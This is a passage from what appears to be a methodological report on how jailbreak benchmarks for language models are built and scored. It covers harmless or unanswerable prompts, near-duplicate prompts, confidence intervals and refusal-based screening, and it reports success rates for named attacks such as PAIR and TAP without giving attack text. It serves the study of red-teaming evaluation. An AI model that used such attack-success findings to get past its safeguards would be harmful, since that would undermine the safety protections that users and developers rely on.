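*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 attacks on nine models. It used 160 questions, ten for each of 16 categories derived from the usage policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. Even with no attack, the success rate ranged from 31% on Llama 2 7B to 52% on Vicuna 7B. Averaged over models, the no-attack rate was 3% for illegal activities, but 83% for adult content and 94% for hiding the use of AI.

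Chouldechova and colleagues read the questions and found that many were harmless. Some of the adult-content questions, for example, asked for tips on using dating apps or for an explanation of how adult websites charge subscribers. They then checked each of the ten questions on political activities against the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force when Chu and colleagues ran their tests. That version banned political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at particular demographic groups. They judged that complying would clearly break the policy for one question, clearly not break it for two, and be borderline for the other seven.

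The most common fault was asking whether the model *could* do something without giving the details it would need. One question asked about campaign materials for various demographic groups but didn't mention politics, and Llama 3 treated it as a marketing question. Other cases depend on how broadly one reads the policy, which also banned "facilitating" these activities. General advice on using AI in lobbying might count as facilitating, or might be too general to help anyone.

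Llama 3 refused the one clear violation, a question about targeting undecided voters. Chu and colleagues report a baseline rate of 90% for Llama 3 in this category, the rate you would get by counting its replies to the other nine questions as successes. If only the clear violation is a valid question, the rate is 0 out of 1. If the borderline questions are also valid, and any reply short of a refusal counts as compliance, the rate is 7 out of 8, or 88%. The result therefore depends almost entirely on whether the seven borderline questions are valid, and careful readers could disagree about that.

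Chu and colleagues picked questions from earlier sets, discarded unsuitable ones, generated more with a language model and screened those by hand. Two annotators then confirmed that each question violated the rule for its category. But the annotators didn't consider what a model might reply, and a question can concern a forbidden topic even if an ordinary answer to it would break no rule. Chu and colleagues attribute the high baselines to the models, suggesting that developers gave less attention in safety training to categories that seem less harmful, or tolerated some violations to keep their models useful.

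Both explanations could be partly true, and only a question-by-question reading of the other 15 categories would show how much each contributes. For political activities, though, the audit is strong evidence against one of Chu and colleagues' conclusions. They point out that attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 succeed at least 80% of the time in this category even though OpenAI explicitly prohibits political activities, but only one of the ten questions clearly tests that prohibition.

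### How harmless prompts hide the effect of a defence

Suppose 30 of the 100 prompts in a test set are harmless and always get an answer, which counts as a success. If an attack succeeds on 20% of the 70 harmful prompts, that adds 14 successes, and the ASR is 44%. A defence that halves the attack's real success rate to 10% reduces those 14 successes to 7, and the ASR to 37%. The ASR has then fallen by only 16% (7/44), although the real success rate has halved.

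In general, if h is the share of harmless prompts and r is the attack's success rate on the rest,

ASR = h + (1 − h) × r

Any difference in r is multiplied by 1 − h, so the defence's ten-point reduction becomes seven points. The relative improvement shrinks much more because the harmless prompts also raise the ASR measured without the defence. This distortion grows as models get safer. If the real rate is 2% and a defence halves it, the ASR falls from 31.4% to 30.7%, which is a relative reduction of about 2% instead of 50%.

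Harmless prompts can also make an ineffective defence look effective. If a defence makes the model refuse half of the harmless prompts and has no other effect, the ASR drops from 44% to 29%. That is about twice the drop from the defence that halved real success, even though the model is no safer and less useful.

Chu and colleagues' results show a similar pattern. The table below averages their published figures across models and attacks for two groups of categories. The first group consists of the four categories that three annotators unanimously classed as violations of general moral principles: illegal activities, hate, terrorism and physical harm. The second consists of professional advice, well-being, adult content, political activities, impersonation and hiding the use of AI.

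| Categories | Success rate, plain (%) | Success rate, attacked (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four "general" categories | 7 | 40 | +33 |
| Six with the highest baselines | 85 | 67 | −18 |
| Remaining six | 20 | 50 | +30 |
| All 16 | 41 | 54 | +13 |

In the six categories with the highest baselines, the average attack makes the models *less* likely to give the forbidden answer. Chu and colleagues explain that some models can't understand a disguised request, while others recognise a familiar jailbreak template and refuse any request that uses it. In the other ten categories, the attacks add about 30 points. The overall figure of 13 points describes neither group well, and a tester who left out the six categories would measure an effect more than twice as large.

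JailbreakBench has much lower baselines. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* reports that, within five attempts, 7% of the benchmark's 100 plain requests succeeded at least once on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude Sonnet 4. With 80 attempts, the rates were 11% and 9%. It is unclear how many of these successes come from harmless requests and how many are failures by the model. But even a small share of harmless prompts can make a defence look less effective. If 7% of prompts are harmless and always succeed, and 20% of the rest succeed, a defence that halves success on the rest reduces the overall rate by only 36%.

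### Prompts that no reply can satisfy

Unlike harmless prompts, unanswerable ones lower the measured attack success rate (ASR). If 30% of a set is unanswerable, an attack that always overcomes the model's refusal can score at most 70%, and one that succeeds on 20% of the answerable prompts scores 14%. A defence that halves real success also halves the ASR, to 7%, so relative comparisons remain accurate even though the ASR itself is too low. These figures assume that the judge rejects invented answers. If it counts them as successes, an unanswerable prompt has much the same effect as a harmless one.

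The two faults can also cancel out. In the last row of this table the ASR before the defence is exactly right, but the defence still looks half as effective as it is.

| Prompt set | ASR before defence (%) | ASR after defence (%) | Apparent reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts valid | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| 30% harmless | 44 | 37 | 16 |
| 30% unanswerable | 14 | 7 | 50 |
| 10% harmless, 40% unanswerable | 20 | 15 | 25 |

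When Souly and colleagues reviewed earlier prompt sets for StrongREJECT, they found some prompts that were impossible to answer and others that were harmless. One set included a question about whether the user had cancer, given "these symptoms", but listed no symptoms. Another included a request for classified information about nuclear weapons, which the researchers hoped was not in any model's training data. A third included a prompt about cannabis edibles, which are legal in many places and which GPT-4 readily discussed.

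For their own set, Souly and colleagues required each prompt to be distinct from the others, detailed enough for a person to grade the reply easily, and simple enough for a moderately capable model to answer. The answer also had to be factual, so that a grader could verify it, and leading models had to refuse the prompt. They kept 92 (7%) of the 1,311 prompts from seven earlier sources and added 221 of their own. The 93% they dropped included near-copies, whole categories and prompts that models answered, so not all of those prompts were necessarily faulty.

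Test prompts should be simple because some models can answer questions that others can't. Suppose a weak model knows enough to answer 60% of a set of prompts and a strong model 90%, and an attack overcomes refusal half the time on both. The attack success rates are then 30% and 45%. This gap correctly shows that an attacker can get more harmful help from the strong model, but it wrongly suggests that the weak model refuses more reliably.

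Vague prompts cause a less predictable error, because the outcome depends on how a model deals with missing details. Two of the political questions show this. When Llama 3 was asked for talking points on an unspecified policy, it chose health insurance and wrote them. When it was asked for policy proposals for an unspecified candidate, it asked for more information. A strict judge would count the first reply as a success and the second as a failure, although the model was apparently willing to help both times. On a set with many such prompts, a model that tends to ask for details would look safer than one that guesses.

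### What GuidedBench changed

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GUIDEDBENCH*, collected 1,823 questions from six sets, including AdvBench, HarmBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench, and reduced them to 200, most of which they rewrote. They required each question to have a malicious aim that violates developers' policies or the laws of most countries, and to be specific enough to answer. They excluded questions wrapped in a story or translated into another language because they considered such changes to be attacks, which do not belong in a base prompt.

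They also excluded questions that sound criminal only because of a word such as "illegally", when the same answer would serve a lawful purpose. This removes many harmless prompts, but also cases in which someone with bad intentions needs ordinary information. Such cases may be a considerable part of real misuse.

The best of ten attacks had an average success rate of 29%, whereas earlier papers had claimed more than 90% for some of the ten. The new questions are not the only possible cause of the drop, because Huang and colleagues also changed the scoring. For each question they wrote a checklist of what a useful answer must contain, with 4.3 items on average, and a reply's score is the share of items it includes. A reply with two of four items gets 0.5, but might have received a 1 under pass-or-fail scoring.

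Separating the two causes would require scoring the old and new questions in the same way. Huang and colleagues instead compare the rankings that different scoring methods produce from replies to the new questions. Most methods that used a language model as judge ranked the attacks in broadly the same order, while a method that searched for refusal phrases almost reversed the order of the attacks that need no access to a model's internals. This is good evidence that the scoring method can change a ranking, but it does not show whether better questions would.

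### What the remedies lose

Subtracting the baseline rate is the simplest correction, but the result is too low because the harmless prompts are still in the denominator. In the example with 30% harmless prompts, subtraction gives 44% − 30% = 14%. Dividing this by the 70% of prompts that are harmful gives the correct 20%. This correction is exact only if the model refuses every harmful prompt without the attack and the attack never stops it from answering a harmless one.

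Subtracting the baseline, which is the success rate of the plain prompts, from an attack's success rate assumes that the baseline reflects flawed prompts rather than a weak model, and that the model still answers those prompts under attack. Neither assumption is safe. Huang and colleagues found that Mixtral-8x7B failed to refuse about 40% of AdvBench, which consists largely of openly harmful requests. Most of that 40% is probably a real weakness of the model, which subtraction would hide. In the data of Chu and colleagues, a well-known role-play template scored 0% on Llama 3 against a baseline of 39%, so subtraction gives the attack a success rate of −39%. Comparing plain and attacked results prompt by prompt is more informative because it shows which prompts the model answers without an attack, but someone still has to read those prompts to find out why.

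Expert review does this directly, provided that the reviewers consider whether an ordinary helpful answer would break the rule, not just whether the topic is forbidden. They also need the text of the rule and its date. Apart from the time it takes, the main drawback of review is its effect on borderline prompts. If reviewers delete them all, only blatant requests remain, which models tend to refuse most reliably, so the ASR may become too low. Calculating the rate with and without the borderline prompts would at least show how much they affect it.

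A third option is to keep only harms that all major developers prohibit, as StrongREJECT does. Policy categories are too coarse to filter prompts on their own, although they look more objective than expert review. All five companies explicitly prohibit seven of the 16 categories in the set by Chu and colleagues. Keeping only those seven would lower the average baseline from 41% to 30%, which is still high. This filter would keep impersonation (88%) and well-being (79%) but drop terrorist content (8%), because OpenAI's policy did not mention it explicitly.

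Similar headings can also cover different rules. In the excerpts on sexual content that Souly and colleagues collected, Anthropic prohibits sexually explicit material in general, while Meta prohibits solicitation and the illegal distribution of material to minors. Policies also change. Souly and colleagues note that OpenAI had recently lifted its ban on military uses, and they list such changes as a limitation of their prompt set.

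The restriction also removes contested harms. Souly and colleagues dropped earlier prompts on politics and lobbying because models almost always answered them. Dropping them makes the remaining results easier to interpret, but the test then can't show whether a model would help manipulate voters. Some of the least contested harms are missing too, for other reasons. Chu and colleagues left out child endangerment after OpenAI warned them that it prohibits submitting such content for any purpose. Souly and colleagues avoided details of child abuse, torture and murder so that other researchers would not hesitate to publish their results.

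Huang and colleagues keep some contested harms in a separate group. Their 180 core questions cover topics on which all the developers' models refuse. Another 20 cover medical, financial and legal advice, political activity and word-for-word copying of protected text, and they use each of these topics only on models that refuse it. The scoring is the same for both groups. Six of the ten attacks ran on all five models:

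| Attack | Average score, core questions (%) | Average score, contested questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer | 19.7 | 17.6 |
| PAIR | 13.8 | 16.4 |
| DRA | 12.4 | 17.0 |
| DeepInception | 8.7 | 26.0 |
| TAP | 6.2 | 21.4 |
| MultiJail | 2.6 | 18.8 |

The three strongest attacks on the core questions are the three weakest on the contested ones. The contested column gives some models more weight than others, but applying the same weights to the core questions doesn't change the order of the attacks there. With only four questions per topic, the order in the contested column could easily be due to chance. The large gap between the two columns for the last three attacks is harder to attribute to chance, and a tester who used only the core questions would have missed it.

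## Duplicates, small subsets and the number of independent tests

Even if every prompt in a set is harmful and answerable, the set can contain much less information than you would expect from its size. Suppose 10 of the 50 requests in the baking test ask for a lemon cake recipe in slightly different words. A model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the others, so the tester learns little from asking all ten. Lemon cake also gets a fifth of the weight in the attack success rate (ASR), whether or not it deserves that much.

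Souly and colleagues count 24 prompts in AdvBench, about 5% of the set, that all ask for bomb-making instructions. Chao and colleagues found duplicated entries in many earlier sets and made sure that each of the 100 prompts in JailbreakBench was unique. But Maple and colleagues point out that there is still no common method for removing repetition from prompt sets.

### How deduplication works

A simple text search finds exact copies, but near-copies require a measure of similarity. Golchin and Wetter used this procedure on AdvBench and on HarmBench's 200 plain requests:

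1. A small language model, in this case a version of Sentence-BERT, turns each prompt into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Prompts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions.
2. The tester computes the cosine similarity of every pair of prompts, which is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. AdvBench's 520 prompts form 134,940 pairs.
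3. The tester sets a threshold and treats any pair above it as near-copies.
4. Near-copies go into the same group, and a prompt without near-copies forms a group of its own.
5. The tester keeps one random prompt from each group and deletes the rest.

With a threshold of 0.9, this reduced AdvBench from 520 prompts to 207 and removed none of the 200 HarmBench requests. Golchin and Wetter therefore measured their AdvBench baseline rate of 3.86% on 207 prompts.

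The amount of repetition depends heavily on the threshold:

| Threshold | AdvBench prompts with at least one near-copy | AdvBench prompts without any |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | About 89% | About 57 |
| 0.95 | Over 45% | Under 286 |
| 0.99 | Over 11% | Under 463 |

For comparison, Golchin and Wetter took random samples from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They matched the sample sizes to the safety sets, because a prompt in a larger set has more chances to resemble another. At a threshold of 0.85, about 89% of AdvBench's prompts had near-copies, compared with just over 6% of 520 mathematics problems. The share was 16% for HarmBench and 3.5% for 200 mathematics problems. HarmBench's share is lower than AdvBench's partly because HarmBench is smaller.

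The comparison with GSM8K probably makes the safety sets look somewhat worse than they are. Many harmful prompts open with the same few words, and Golchin and Wetter note that shared openings can raise all the similarity scores in a set. They chose their version of Sentence-BERT to limit this effect. Each mathematics problem also has its own story and numbers, which help separate its vector from the others. But neither effect fully explains a gap as large as 94% against 11%, or the prompts that match almost exactly, with a similarity of 0.99.

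### Where deduplication goes wrong

Golchin and Wetter acknowledge that no threshold is generally accepted, and a small change can matter a lot. At 0.85, 16% of the HarmBench requests have a near-copy. If all 200 requests survive at 0.9, none can have a near-copy at that threshold. Yet they also describe 0.9 as the threshold HarmBench needs to reach 85% uniqueness. If 15% of the requests still had near-copies at 0.9, grouping them would leave at most 185 requests rather than 200.

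Grouping can also put very different prompts together. Suppose a request for a lemon cake is similar to one for a lemon tart, which is similar to one for an apple tart. If a prompt needs to be a near-copy of only one member to join a group, all three requests end up in the same group, although the first and last have little in common. With a similarity threshold of 0.9, neighbours can be up to 26 degrees apart. The first and third prompts can then be 52 degrees apart, a similarity of only 0.62, and the first and fourth can have a similarity as low as 0.22. Golchin and Wetter's rule allows such chains. A stricter rule, requiring every pair in a group to exceed the threshold, would split some near-copies between groups.

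More basically, similar wording does not imply the same intent. One of JailbreakBench's pairs of harmful and harmless prompts contrasts a request for a fake charity's business plan with a request to describe businesses that have misused donations. The two share a subject and some vocabulary, but a model should refuse only the first. Templates cause a similar problem within harmful sets. Beyer and colleagues point out that 20 of the more than 1,900 prompts in HarmfulQA ask how to use cultural studies for various harmful ends. A similarity score may treat these as near-copies because they share a template. It can also fail to match two requests that have the same aim but few words in common. For a few hundred prompts, a person can read the proposed groups and correct them.

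Even when prompts are grouped perfectly, the tester still has to choose which one to keep from each group. Golchin and Wetter argue that one response per group is enough to test a model on that intent. This is doubtful, because their own experiment shows how much refusals can depend on wording. Similarly, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that paraphrasing the questions in ordinary benchmarks lowered models' scores considerably, although their ranking stayed fairly stable. If near-copies get different answers, keeping a random one adds noise. The tester can avoid this by keeping them all and giving each prompt in a group of m a weight of 1/m. The group then counts once, and its result is an average over several wordings.

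### Repetition changes the weights

Repetition affects both the ASR and its margin of error, and correcting one does not always correct the other. It changes the ASR because intents with more copies get more weight. AdvBench has 24 bomb-making prompts. An attack that succeeds on 40% of the other 496 prompts has an overall ASR of 38.2% if it fails on all 24 and 42.8% if it succeeds on all 24. This one topic can therefore move the ASR by 4.6 points, compared with 0.2 for a single prompt.

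The effect is larger in a more repetitive set. Suppose 40 of 100 baking prompts are near-copies of the lemon cake request, and the attack succeeds on 80% of these and on 30% of the other 60. The ASR is 50%. If the tester keeps only one lemon cake request, the expected ASR falls to (0.8 + 18) / 61 = 31%.

The better figure depends on the target population. If lemon cake accounts for 40% of the forbidden requests that people send, 50% is correct and deduplication introduces a 19-point bias. If the 61 distinct requests are equally important, 31% is correct. Deduplication replaces one set of weights with another. For AdvBench, though, there is little reason to defend the original weights, because they reflect what a language model tended to generate rather than what people ask for.

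Golchin and Wetter argue that repetition makes models look safer than they are. That is plausible if the repeated intents are notorious ones that developers have trained their models to refuse. But repetition can also make models look less safe, since an attack that does well on a repeated intent gets credit for it many times.

### Repetition makes the margin of error too small

The usual standard error treats each prompt as an independent test. Suppose a set has n prompts in groups of m near-copies. Each prompt's mark has variance v, and any two marks in the same group have correlation r. Marks from different groups are independent.

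The variance of the sum of all the marks is the sum of their variances plus the covariances between them, with each pair counted in both orders. There are n variances of size v. Each prompt has m − 1 near-copies, which gives n(m − 1) covariances of size r × v. Dividing the total by n² gives the variance of the average:

variance of the ASR = (v / n) × [1 + (m − 1)r]

The factor in square brackets is the design effect, and dividing n by it gives the effective sample size. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, attributes the design effect to the survey statistician Leslie Kish.

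For 520 prompts in groups of 10 with a within-group correlation of 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2. The set therefore gives the same precision as 520 / 8.2, or about 63, independent prompts. If the ASR is 50%, the standard error rises from 2.2 to 6.3 percentage points, and the 95% interval widens from 46–54% to 38–62%. The equivalent number of independent prompts would be 520 if the correlation were zero and 52, the number of groups, if it were 1.

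A correlation of 0.8 is a fairly strong assumption. At an ASR of 50%, it means that two near-copies get the same mark 90% of the time, whereas unrelated prompts would agree 50% of the time by chance. Miller gives measured figures for MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. Accounting for the grouping of translations by question made the standard error 1.88 times as large, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28. At that level, the 520 prompts in the example would be worth about 148 independent prompts. Near-copies in a single language probably agree more often than translations do, because models are better at some languages than others, but how much more would have to be measured.

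When groups differ in size, using the average for m can greatly overstate the effective sample size. The correct value is the sum of the squared group sizes divided by n. Suppose AdvBench's 520 prompts had no repetition apart from the 24 about bomb-making. The average group would contain 1.05 prompts, and with a correlation of 0.8 the formula would give an effective sample size of about 500. The correct value of m is (24² + 496) / 520 = 2.06, which gives a design effect of 1.85 and an effective sample size of about 281, so the one large group reduces the effective sample size by nearly half.

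Using each prompt several times creates the same problem. The MLCommons jailbreak test produced about 23,000 answers under attack from at most 264 independent requests. Some topics are hard for every attack and every model, so answers that share a base prompt are correlated. Treating all 23,000 answers as independent would make the confidence interval for the success rate on new requests far too narrow.

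### Clustered standard errors and resampling by group

The design effect requires a value for the correlation. Clustered standard errors avoid this by using the marks directly. In Miller's formula, the squared standard error is the ordinary one plus an extra term for pairs within the same group:

clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1 / n²) × sum of (sᵢ − ASR)(sⱼ − ASR)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the marks of two different prompts in the same group, and the sum includes each pair in both orders. If near-copies tend to succeed or fail together, most products are positive and the standard error grows. If their results are no more alike than those of other prompts, the products roughly cancel out.

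In a set of eight baking prompts made up of four pairs of near-copies, an attack succeeds on both prompts in two pairs and fails on both in the other two, so the ASR is 50%. The ordinary squared standard error is 0.25 / 8 = 0.03125, which gives a standard error of about 18 points. The clustered version also multiplies the two marks' differences from the ASR within each pair. Every mark differs from the ASR by 0.5, and near-copies are always on the same side, so each product is 0.25. Counting each pair in both orders gives eight products, which add up to 2, and dividing by 8² gives another 0.03125. The clustered standard error is √(0.03125 + 0.03125) = √0.0625, or 25 points, the same as for four independent prompts.

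The correction can be large. For DROP, which has 9,622 reading questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error about three times the ordinary one (1.34 against 0.44). For RACE-H, another reading test with far fewer questions per passage, the clustered error was only 10% larger. He recommends reporting the number of groups next to the number of questions. He also gives a version for comparing two models, which replaces each mark with the difference between the models' marks. Near-copies that raise both models' scores by the same amount add nothing to the error of the difference, but they increase it when one model's lead is similar across the questions in a group.

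Resampling by group, also called a cluster bootstrap, is another way to calculate an interval. With 52 groups, the tester draws 52 groups at random, allowing the same group to come up more than once, and calculates the ASR from all the prompts in them. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The software library *evalci* (2026) uses this method. Drawing single prompts would be wrong because it would treat near-copies as independent again.

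Both methods need a reasonable number of groups. *GYROval* puts the usual minimum for clustered standard errors at about 50, and warns that with 11 to 20 groups, a test that should give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 8–12% of the time. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several methods on simulated results with a known true success rate. With 100 independent questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. In small samples, intervals from ordinary resampling were also too narrow, as were clustered intervals when questions came in groups.

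For grouped questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian model in which each group has its own success rate, drawn from a distribution around the overall rate. It was the only method they tried that had the right coverage at every sample size. The test conditions were somewhat favourable to it, because they generated the data from the same kind of model. Even so, ordinary clustered standard errors are clearly risky for a set of 50 prompts in 20 groups. Miller's advice to use the standard formulas assumes many questions, so the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest.

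### Small subsets

Many jailbreak studies use only part of a prompt set. Beyer and colleagues list evaluations with 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts. One reason is the compute required, since by their count a widely used automated attack with default settings needs 256,000 forward passes through the model for each prompt. Some researchers also want harder prompts or want to remove poor ones.

The table shows the 95% margin of error at an ASR of 50%, using the usual formula. The last column assumes that every prompt has one near-copy in the subset, with a correlation of 0.8.

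| Prompts | Margin, all independent (points) | Margin, prompts in pairs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | ±15.5 | ±20.8 |
| 50 | ±13.9 | ±18.6 |
| 100 | ±9.8 | ±13.1 |
| 159 | ±7.8 | ±10.4 |
| 520 | ±4.3 | ±5.8 |

Beyer and colleagues calculate an interval of 41.7% to 58.3% for 75 successes on 150 prompts, which fits this pattern. Even larger sets can be too small to detect the differences that matter between leading models. Beyer and colleagues estimate from a published chart that OpenAI's o1 correctly answered 232 of 250 harmless requests that sound dangerous, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 222. The difference of four percentage points is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.12). Their test treated the two results as independent, but both models received the same requests, so a paired test might have been more sensitive.

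Small subsets are adequate for large effects, as Beyer and colleagues accept. If an attack succeeds on all of 50 independent prompts, the 95% Wilson interval, one of the methods Bowyer and colleagues recommend for small samples, runs from 93% to 100%. If it fails on all 50, the interval runs from 0% to 7%. The usual formula gives a margin of error of zero in both cases, which wrongly suggests certainty. This matters for safety claims because a model that gives no harmful answers to 50 prompts could still answer one request in 20 harmfully.

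Many papers include little or no record of how the researchers chose their subset, so readers often can't check whether the choice was fair. Suppose an attack succeeds on 40% of a 520-prompt set. A random subset of 50 will typically give a rate within about 7 points of that. A researcher who draws ten random subsets and reports the highest rate can expect it to be about 50%, without changing the attack, the model or the judge. The published interval would be the ordinary one for 50 prompts, and readers couldn't tell that the subset was the best of ten.

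Choosing prompts by their results can inflate the measured success rate even more. The attack succeeds on 208 of the 520 prompts, so a researcher could select 50 of those 208 and report a rate of 100%. Less deliberate choices can also inflate the rate. A researcher might develop an attack on some convenient prompts and later report results on the same ones, or drop a few prompts as "low quality" after seeing the attack fail on them. Beyer and colleagues warn that poor documentation makes studies hard to reproduce and may hide an overlap between training and test prompts, but they do not accuse anyone of choosing subsets by their results.

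They suggest releasing each new prompt set with a small fixed subset for development and using the full set for main claims. This would remove most of the freedom to choose prompts, but Beyer and colleagues see a risk that reviewers come to accept results on the subset alone. They also dispute that small subsets save resources overall, because if every paper uses different prompts, the next researcher has to rerun all the earlier attacks to compare them fairly. Selecting the most informative prompts for a small subset could be a more principled way to reduce the amount of testing.

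### Fifty prompts from AdvBench

*For Research Purpose Only* (2026) describes a subset of 50 AdvBench prompts as the most common benchmark in earlier work on attacks that need no access to a model's internals. The subset comes from the 2023 paper that introduced the PAIR attack. *Graph of Attacks* (2025) gives three reasons for using it: the cost of running the full set, consistency with earlier papers, and the many duplicates in AdvBench. Nguyen and colleagues also chose it to avoid duplicates and near-duplicates.

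The last reason is a good one. Suppose again that AdvBench consisted of 52 groups of 10 with a correlation of 0.8. At an ASR of 50%, the full set would give a standard error of 6.3 points. Fifty prompts from 50 different groups would give 7.1 points, which is almost the same precision with about a tenth of the prompts. A random 50 would give about 9.2 points, because some groups would supply several prompts. In the real AdvBench, a random 50 includes 2.3 bomb-making prompts on average and has a 69% chance of including at least two. Golchin and Wetter rightly warn that near-copies can take up much of a small subset.

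Even with 50 prompts from different groups, the margin of error is about ±14 points at an ASR of 50%, and choosing the prompts by hand may favour certain topics or wordings. Nguyen and colleagues are careful not to claim that the differences between their eight attacks are statistically significant.

"Fifty AdvBench prompts" can also refer to different subsets. *VERA* (2025) used the 50 questions that are "most harmful" according to another paper. *Towards Universal and Black-Box Query-Response Only Attack on LLMs with QROA* (2024) describes choosing 50 at random and cites work by Mehrotra and colleagues as a precedent. *Graph of Attacks* also cites Mehrotra and colleagues, but for the curated subset. A reader who compares ASRs from such papers may unknowingly be comparing results on different prompts. Models may refuse the most harmful prompts most reliably, which would make an attack look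 weaker on them than on a random 50.

### Comparing full and deduplicated sets

To isolate the effect of repetition, a researcher would have to calculate the ASR of the same attack on the same model with and without the near-copies. One run on the full set is enough to calculate both the ordinary average and the average of the group averages, with no extra queries. The difference between them is the effect of giving repeated prompts extra weight. The closest published comparisons don't isolate this effect because they change something else.

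*Sockpuppetting* (2026) tested several simple attacks on the first 100 AdvBench prompts and then on all 520. On each model, the rates for the two sets differed by no more than a few points, and the attacks ranked in mostly the same order. Such small differences are unsurprising, because at an ASR of 50%, a random 100 prompts would typically differ from the full set by up to about 4.5 points by chance alone. The result gives some support for using the first 100 prompts as a stand-in for AdvBench. But both sets contain near-copies, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen without them.

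*LIAR* (2024) tested one attack on several prompt sets, including JailbreakBench, whose prompts are all distinct. These are the success rates with a single attempt:

| Prompt set | Prompts | Vicuna-7B (%) | Vicuna-13B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, first part | 104 | 12.6 | 10.9 |
| AdvBench, second part | 312 | 14.5 | 8.3 |
| JailbreakBench | 100 | 20.7 | 16.2 |
| Do-Not-Answer | 939 | 24.4 | 22.8 |

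The rates on JailbreakBench are 5 to 8 points higher than those on AdvBench, while the two parts of AdvBench differ by only 2 to 3 points. This may be because AdvBench repeats intents that models refuse well, but JailbreakBench's different topics and authors could also explain the gap. Prompt length and complexity may matter too, since they vary between datasets, and *LIAR* describes the prompts in Do-Not-Answer as shorter and simpler.

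The most direct evidence on reweighting comes from ordinary benchmarks. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, studied four tests of reasoning, common sense and summarising, with 8 to 14 models on each. To check whether models tended to succeed and fail on the same prompts, they first shuffled each model's results across the prompts many times, which preserves its average but destroys any pattern. The real results were more alike from prompt to prompt than chance would explain.

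Ailem and colleagues then grouped prompts on which the models had performed similarly, and either kept one typical prompt per group or gave the prompts unequal weights. Scores shifted by up to 10%, and models moved by up to five places in a ranking of 14. Some of this movement could be random error, particularly where they kept only one prompt per group. Prompts with similar meanings tended to produce similar results, but Ailem and colleagues think shared weaknesses of the models more likely caused most of the similarity in results. If the same is true of jailbreak tests, two prompts with little wording in common could still be partly redundant, and the effective sample size would be smaller than the number of prompts even after near-copies of the text were removed.

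## Keeping prompts according to whether models refuse them

Some builders of jailbreak sets send each candidate prompt in its plain form to one or more models, called the screening panel, and drop the prompts that those models answer. If a model already answers the lemon cake request, an attack has no refusal to overcome, so a success on that prompt is no evidence that the attack works. Screening also removes many harmless prompts before anyone has to read them, because models usually answer those.

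For StrongREJECT, a strict example, Souly and colleagues applied other criteria but also sent prompts from earlier sets to nine models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and two versions of Llama, and kept a prompt only if all nine refused it. A program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "I cannot generate", and the researchers sorted the remaining answers by hand. They did not hand-sort the answers the program had marked as refusals, so a model that opened with a refusal phrase and then helped anyway would still have counted as refusing.

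One drawback of screening is that it removes harmful prompts the model wrongly answers, along with the harmless ones. A strictly screened set therefore can't be used to show that a model helps with undisguised harmful requests. A second, statistical drawback arises because a model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time.

### Regression to the mean

Language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose a tester has 100 candidate prompts. The target model never answers 50 of them and answers each of the other 50 with probability 0.4, so the true baseline rate is 20%. The tester sends each prompt once and keeps those that the model refuses. This keeps all 50 prompts that the model never answers and, on average, 30 of the others. The model has refused every prompt in the new set of about 80, so the tester records a baseline of 0%.

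The tester now applies an attack that has no effect. The model refuses the 50 prompts that it always refuses but answers 40% of the other 30, which counts as 12 successes. The attack success rate (ASR) is 12 / 80 = 15%, and all of it appears to be caused by the attack.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. When researchers select a group for its extreme scores on one measurement, the group's average on a second measurement will be closer to the population's (Morton and Torgerson, 2005, *Regression to the mean*). People can then mistake the change for the effect of a treatment. Here the population average is 20%, and the selected prompts' average rises from 0% to 15%.

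The selection formula gives the same result. If p is the probability that the model answers a plain prompt, the prompt survives one round of screening with probability 1 − p, and the baseline of the screened set is

E[p(1 − p)] / E[1 − p]

In the example, this is 0.12 / 0.80 = 0.15. If the tester requires k refusals in a row, 1 − p becomes (1 − p)ᵏ in both places.

| Refusals required | Prompts kept, on average | Baseline when asked again (%) |
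|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 80 | 15.0 |
| 2 | 68 | 10.6 |
| 3 | 61 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 54 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 50 | 0.2 |

Repeated screening works in this example because the model answers the two kinds of prompt at very different rates. If it answered each of the 100 prompts with a probability of 20%, the surviving prompts would still have a baseline of 20%, however many refusals the tester required. But the baseline estimated from the screening responses would still be 0%.

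A similar problem is well documented in image recognition. Researchers built a new test set to replicate ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on it. They had tried to make the two sets equally easy by matching them on the share of human annotators who accepted each photograph's label, using about ten annotators per photograph. But the new photographs came from a pool in which acceptance was probably lower, so high scores among them were often partly due to chance.

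Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, measured acceptance again with 40 annotators per photograph. Acceptance for the new set was 2 points higher than for ImageNet in the original measurements, but 4.5 points lower in the repeated ones. After they corrected for the bias, only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

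Engstrom and colleagues compare the problem to tossing fair coins ten times each and keeping those that land heads every time. Judged by those tosses alone, the remaining coins seem certain to land heads, and only new tosses can show that they are fair.

### How far a single refusal can be trusted

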